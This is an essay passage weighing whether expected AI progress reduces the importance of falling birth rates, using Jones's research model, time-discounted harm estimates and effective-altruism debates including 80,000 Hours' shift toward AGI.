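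Alexander's numbers also imply that progress ends, though he doesn't say so. If science slows tenfold every century, all future science adds up to about 43 years of progress at today's speed, even with a steady population. If the number of researchers also falls by 30% a century, the total is about 38 years. On his assumptions, humanity therefore loses less than six years of progress at today's speed to depopulation. He is right that this loss is small, but only because he assumes such a severe slowdown that little progress remains in either case. In Jones's calibration, science slows about fourfold over the first century, and a shrinking population makes far more difference.

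In an interview with Stanford's business school, reported in *Baby Bust* (Gilson, 2022), Jones said that living standards in his model never fall and that stagnation is "not right around the corner". But he warned that encouraging births may no longer work if a government waits too long. He also listed advances in AI among the unknowns.

Spears and Geruso argue more broadly in their 2025 book *After the Spike* that other people are a source of progress as well as rivals for what exists. Some discover things, and many more help pay for things that are expensive to provide for the first user but cheap for the next, such as a railway line or a drug for a rare disease. The Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* likewise expects people to be poorer on average if the world's population settles at a smaller size rather than a larger one, though it considers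 the falling share of working-age people a more urgent problem.

John Quiggin replies that far more people could train as scientists, which is a strong answer for this century and the next. If one person in a thousand does research now and the population falls by 1% a year, gradually raising that share to one in a hundred would hold the number of researchers steady for about 230 years. The new researchers need not be less able, either. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* describes another of Jones's papers, about how many brilliant researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women out. Jones doubts that education can make up for numbers, but his argument concerns a population heading for zero, where one very well-taught person has to replace a billion, while Quiggin's only needs to cover the next few generations.

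### Counting AI as researchers

AI could enter Jones's formula in two ways, with very different results. It might make each human researcher more productive, which raises α. If a one-time, permanent improvement made everyone ten times better at finding ideas, then in the version where ideas get harder to find, income per person would eventually level off at about 3.1 times today's level instead of 1.6. Progress would still stop because the number of people using AI would keep falling.

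AI systems might instead do research themselves, which would add to *N*. Suppose they now do 1% as much research as people do, and that their contribution grows by 10% a year while the human one falls by 1%. AI overtakes people after about 44 years. Total effort dips to about 87% of today's level after a little over two decades, then rises for as long as AI keeps growing. Population decline therefore reduces research only temporarily. In the long run, the pace of discovery depends on how fast the world can add computing power, and birth rates no longer affect it.

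In 2026, AI doing researchers' work stopped being hypothetical in some fields. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The AI Futures Project also estimates that AI is speeding up one laboratory's own research.

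Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof. A new drug still has to be tested in people, and a telescope still takes years to build. If even a modest part of a research project still needs people, that part can hold up the rest, and the number of people matters again. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is therefore important, because Jones's result is less worrying if more of science turns out to resemble mathematics.

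AI can also supply only the researchers that Spears and Geruso describe, not the paying customers. It can look for a treatment for a rare disease, but it doesn't add patients to help pay for one. Smith similarly argues that firms invest in robots because they expect someone to buy what the robots make. Cheap AI research would ease the problem by lowering the cost that customers have to share, but it would do less to lower construction costs, such as concrete and steel.

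Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects population decline to cause a pause in innovation that begins in about forty years and lasts for centuries, and he gives human-level AI before then only an "off chance". The pause is a fair reading of the demography if AI stays a tool, although Jones's arithmetic suggests that research would fade slowly rather than stop suddenly. After forty years of decline at 1% a year, two-thirds of the research effort would remain. Hanson's doubt about AI is much harder to accept. The machine-learning researchers' combined forecast gives even odds of human-level AI by 2047, well before his pause would begin, and they answered before AI systems were settling problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

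## Should expected AI progress change which problems get attention?

Alexander's reasoning would apply to any problem that is slow to arrive. If something will probably transform the world before a harm falls due, that harm deserves less weight today. This matters for cause prioritisation, the practice of comparing problems to decide where extra money or effort does the most good. As a formula, the inference is:

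expected harm = sum over all years of (harm in that year × chance that no transformation has happened yet)

The weights come from Alexander's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, where he put the chance of reaching 2100 without a transformation at 5–10%. If the yearly chance of a transformation, given that none has happened yet, is constant from 2022, it would be about 2.9% for the 10% forecast and 3.8% for the 5% forecast.

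| Year of the harm | Weight if 10% remains by 2100 | Weight if 5% remains by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 72% | 66% |
| 2050 | 44% | 34% |
| 2100 | 10% | 5% |

Alexander doesn't assume a constant yearly chance. But that assumption gives a result close to his other estimate, which was even odds that the world would still be recognisable in 2050.

Each weight discounts future harm without reducing it to zero. Suppose low birth rates do 1 unit of harm in 2033, 3 units in 2050 and 10 units in 2100. With the weights in the middle column, those harms count for about 0.7, 1.3 and 1.0 units. The harm in 2100 is no longer the largest, but it still counts for more than the harm in 2033. Someone who accepts all of Alexander's numbers therefore has a good reason to worry less about 2100. But they don't have a reason to follow his recommendation to stop thinking about it, unless the harm is small before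 discounting.

The formula also treats any harm after a transformation as zero. But AI could make some countries very rich while a poorer, ageing country still lacked nurses. If a fifth of the harm remained after the transformation, the weight on harms in 2100 would rise from 10% to 28%, and the weight on those in 2050 from 44% to 55%. The change is largest for the late harms, the ones Alexander wants to dismiss.

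### The Collinses' reply

Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple who campaign for higher birth rates, made their case in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. They expect trouble early because cities have fixed bills. If a city spends half its budget on pensions and debt and its tax base shrinks by 30%, the money for everything else falls from half the original budget to a fifth, a drop of 60%.

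A reader objected that AI would probably make demographic collapse irrelevant. The Collinses replied that AI could be a "deus ex machina" that rescues everyone, but that this was no excuse for dismissing the problem. They said the same of almost any problem, from climate change to the risk that AI itself destroys humanity.

The Collinses are right that the inference generalises, and anyone who uses it only against worries about birth rates is applying a double standard. But the risk from AI is a bad example, because the transformation could not prevent a harm that arrives with it. Climate change is a better example. Much of its damage would come late in the century, so the same weights apply, at least to the part that advanced technology could prevent or repair. Another reader answered that AI was more likely to reduce the amount of work people have to do than to solve either of the Collinses'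 examples. That is reasonable, since replacing labour is much of what AI companies are trying to do.

The discount also depends on when a remedy starts to work. Suppose the 2.9% yearly chance is counted from 2027. A child born that year would work from 2047 to 2092, between the ages of 20 and 65, and those years would get an average weight of about 31%. For a nurse who immigrates in 2027 at 25 and works until 65, the average weight is about 59%. Both add a worker to an ageing country, but expected AI progress reduces the value of the birth far more.

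The same difference appears in global health. In 2022 GiveWell, which recommends charities, discounted future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for upheavals that might prevent those benefits. A critic on the forum thought that allowance far too low, since an even chance of transformative AI by 2040, which one well-known forecaster had given, implies about 3.8% a year from AI alone. Raising the total rate to 7% would cut the estimated value of deworming charities by about 45%, because most of the benefit comes when treated children grow up and earn more. The estimated value of a bed net that saves a child from malaria next year would fall very little. Even so, GiveWell had told an earlier questioner that it didn't expect a 10% rate to change its list of top charities, which is possible if the alternatives are much worse.

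In animal welfare, *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* gives cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, as one of the clearest cases where work might not produce results in time. Giving shrimp producers equipment that stuns the animals before slaughter, by contrast, can help almost immediately. But a grantmaker in the field has pointed out that AI could also make some slow work more valuable. If AI solved the scientific problems of cultivated meat, regulation would become the main obstacle, so lobbying for good rules now would be worth more.

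The case for giving a problem less attention because of expected AI progress is therefore strongest when the problem's harms and remedies both come late. A labour shortage in 2080, with birth subsidies as the remedy, is about as clear an example as any. The case is weaker for a pension fund that will run out of money in 2032.

### Hedging against slow AI

Confident forecasts of upheaval have failed before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would rule the world. A planner who was certain of this would have ignored pensions for 2000, when people who were sixteen in 1951 turned 65 and needed them.

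Russell's error shows why a forecast needs some allowance for being wrong altogether, as well as for being a few years out, though it doesn't show that today's forecasters are wrong about AI. That allowance has a large effect on the late weights. Suppose someone gives AI even odds of transforming the world by 2032, or about an 11% chance each year from 2026. The weight on harm in 2050 is then only 6%, and the weight on 2100 is practically zero. If the same person admits a 20% chance that this forecast is mistaken and the true rate is 1% a year, the weight on 2050 rises to 21% and the weight on 2100 to about 10%, with nearly all of the 2100 weight coming from the slow case. How much they should care about 2100 therefore depends more on their confidence in the forecast than on the date they give for even odds.

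The best argument for trying to raise birth rates while expecting AI soon is that a baby boom could matter a great deal if AI stalls, even though it would come too late to help if AI arrives in 2032. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note about when to spend resources on making AI go well, separates the probability of each timeline from the good that effort would do if that timeline came true. Applying the same method to births, if the slow case has a 20% chance, a programme's benefits in that case must be worth five times its cost for it to break even overall. That is a demanding standard, though a cheap programme might meet it.

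At least one funder seems to have been willing to divide its money between causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, better known for supporting work on AI risk, gave the Collinses' organisation $482,000 in the second half of 2022, according to a forum reader.

The usual objection to the hedge is that AI would arrive long before the world ran short of people, even if forecasts are far too early. In a 2026 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a critic of Elon Musk noted that he expects AI to surpass all of humanity combined by about 2030 and still calls birth rates a top priority. If AI took ten times as long as Musk thinks, it would still arrive around 2066. That is a fair reply to fears of extinction, but it is weaker for South Korea, which by then would have had forty more years of very low fertility. It also overlooks the possibility that governments could decide to hold AI back for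 decades, even if the forecasts were otherwise sound.

A government could also wait before deciding on expensive birth subsidies. If AI is as close as the AI Futures Project believes, much of the uncertainty will be gone by the mid-2030s. Waiting until then would leave the country with eight or ten small year groups of schoolchildren. Some pronatalists fear it would do more harm than that. One forum reader argued that as parents become rarer, voters and employers do less for them, which makes having children even less attractive. If that is true, waiting may make the problem harder to reverse. But this is more a reason to protect things that make parenthood easier, such as family housing, than to pay for births at any price. Those protections would be worth having even if AI arrived as soon as predicted.

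### When the people themselves are what matters

The harm discussed so far is having too few people to do what needs doing. Some people worry about a falling population for a different reason, which is that they think most lives are good and it is better if more people are born.

The philosopher Richard Chappell defended this view in a 2025 review of Spears and Geruso's *After the Spike* for the Effective Altruism Forum. He endorsed the book's principle that more good is better, other things being equal, and that good lives are among the goods. Spears and Geruso ask anyone who thinks the world had enough people when it had half as many to imagine that half the people they love had never existed. They wouldn't miss those people, but knowing them now, they can see the loss. Chappell denies that this gives anybody a duty to have children, just as donating a kidney can be good without being obligatory.

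Automation only partly answers him, because a robot that does a missing nurse's job doesn't replace the life the nurse would have had. The date-weighted formula also works differently for a life than for a labour shortage. The shortage stops mattering once machines do the work, so its weight falls with every year in which AI might arrive. But a child born in 2027 will still matter in 2040, even if AI has changed the economy by then. If the change is good, the rest of that child's life may be longer and happier than anyone now expects. The life should be discounted only by the chance of a catastrophe that ends or ruins it, which is lower than the chance that a transformation happens at all. Someone optimistic about AI could therefore have more reason to want children born, even while caring less about who will pay for pensions.

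AI might still help with this concern by making children cheaper and less tiring to raise, or by one day making it possible to create digital people, minds that run on computers. Alexander's broadest claim, that nobody can usefully speculate about the world after a singularity, also applies to how many people there will be then, but not to the good lives that could begin before it.

Even so, wanting more good lives needn't make birth rates a priority. An assessment on the same forum in November 2022 accepted that extra happy lives are valuable and that the far future matters enormously, but still concluded that population growth does orders of magnitude less good than the top causes.

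The assessment's main argument was about digital people, who could be copied easily, might never die, and could live where human bodies can't. If they ever exist, they would probably outnumber biological humans so heavily that today's birth rates wouldn't affect the total population. According to the assessment, the chance of such technology within a thousand years is above 50%, but even 10% would be enough, because so much of the possible value lies in that future.

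This is nearly the reverse of how Alexander treats a small probability. He sets aside a 5–10% chance because it is small, while the assessment would let a 10% chance dominate the decision because the stakes are huge. Both conclude that birth rates matter little, but they can't both be relying on a general rule about small chances. A pronatalist could use the assessment's method to argue that the unlikely future without AI deserves attention because people matter most there. To rebut this, Alexander would have to show that the stakes in that future are modest, as he tries to do in the first eight parts of his post. The argument from digital people also depends on their being conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be.

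The assessment's other argument was about economic growth. Income per person in the United States grew by about 2% a year over six decades. Charles Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth, and 0.7 points to a rise in the share of people doing research. According to both the assessment and Quiggin, that share still has plenty of room to grow.

The 0.3 points understate the loss if populations start to shrink. If a falling population reduces income growth by about as much as a growing one increased it, the difference is 0.6 points a year, and after a century income would be about 45% lower than if the population had kept growing. That would be a serious loss by ordinary standards, but it looks small in the assessment because the comparison is with preventing human extinction.

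The cost of raising births is another reason to give underpopulation lower priority. Another forum writer compared an estimate of about $300,000 in subsidies for each extra American birth with GiveWell's figure of about $3,100 to save a life in Nigeria. Even if creating a life were as good as saving one, the subsidies would do about a hundredth as much good per dollar. Other ways to raise births may be cheaper. By one estimate, American car-seat rules prevent around 8,000 births a year, because a third child often means buying a larger car. Loosening the rules would cost the government little, though it could put children at risk.

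The forum asked readers replying to Chappell's review how strongly they agreed that depopulation is bad, and their answers ran from complete agreement to complete disagreement. One reader objected that doubling the population would also double the number of people with depression, from 280 million to 560 million. Others thought that only people who exist, or will exist anyway, can be harmed. On that view, automation would resolve much more of the worry, because what remains is mostly about living standards. A reader who expected AI to make up for lost economic growth saw little harm in a modest decline. Another wanted governments to take depopulation more seriously but didn't want any money moved to it from AI risk, animal welfare or global poverty.

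An economist who had helped with the book's research raised another doubt. If humanity will invent a technology that destroys it after 200 billion lives' worth of progress, adding people now would only bring that day forward, and the same number of people would ever live. He still leaned towards thinking depopulation is bad, but with less confidence than the book expresses. If AI is that technology, faster progress could be a drawback of a larger population as well as its main economic benefit.

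### How 80,000 Hours changed its priorities

Expected AI progress has already changed what some organisations do. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that helps people find careers in which they can do a lot of good. In March 2025 it announced, in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept producing advice about many others. It planned to do little or no new research on careers unconnected with AI, though it would keep its old articles online and still list some of those jobs on its job board.

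80,000 Hours gave three main reasons. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so there was limited time to influence them. And its staff could help more people do that while there was still time. It described the decision as a bet that might not succeed.

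A problem can lose priority because AI will remove it, or because work on AI does more good even if the problem remains. Alexander makes the first argument about underpopulation. 80,000 Hours made the second about almost every problem other than AI, and none of the reasons it gave was that AI would make those problems moot. The second argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require predicting what AI will do to malaria or pensions, though it does require that extra work on AI helps. The group came closer to Alexander's argument when it advised people in other fields to consider projects that produce results sooner.

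Some of its supporters were dismayed. One wrote on the forum that if AI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, whether or not they believed in short timelines. The same critic wanted the AI work done under a new name, because no smaller group could quickly replace a trusted adviser with a thirteen-year record. Another warned that if AI progress levelled off, the group's credibility would suffer for years. Staff replied that the real choice was how to use the people and website they already had, and that work on nuclear weapons and pandemics still counted where it would help the world cope with AI.

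A forum user called untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours promise in advance to return to a broader range of problems if investment in AI fell below a stated level, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. The group had said it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong, but a public threshold would be harder to explain away. Others complained that the movement was treating the question of which problem matters most as settled. Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, agreed there were some worrying signs and wanted more research comparing causes. But Koehler thought it hard to stay open to changing course while pursuing one aim with enough focus to succeed.

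The bet looks better now than it did then, given how quickly forecasts have shortened. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) still ranked the dangers of advanced AI first "by a considerable margin". It estimated that only a few thousand people were working on them, compared with millions on conventional social issues. It also said its priorities would change if it stopped believing AI was the most pressing problem.

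Funders in other fields can respond to expected AI progress without leaving those fields. Deena Mousa, a programme officer who works on priorities in global health, has invited proposals for improving health and incomes in a world that AI transforms. She notes that global health philanthropy has usually assumed the future would be fairly continuous with the past. She treats AI as something that may change which health problems are tractable, but still asks who benefits, by how much and at what cost. A government worried about ageing could similarly ask how much good each pension reform, visa scheme or child benefit would do before AI arrives, and how much it would do if AI is late.
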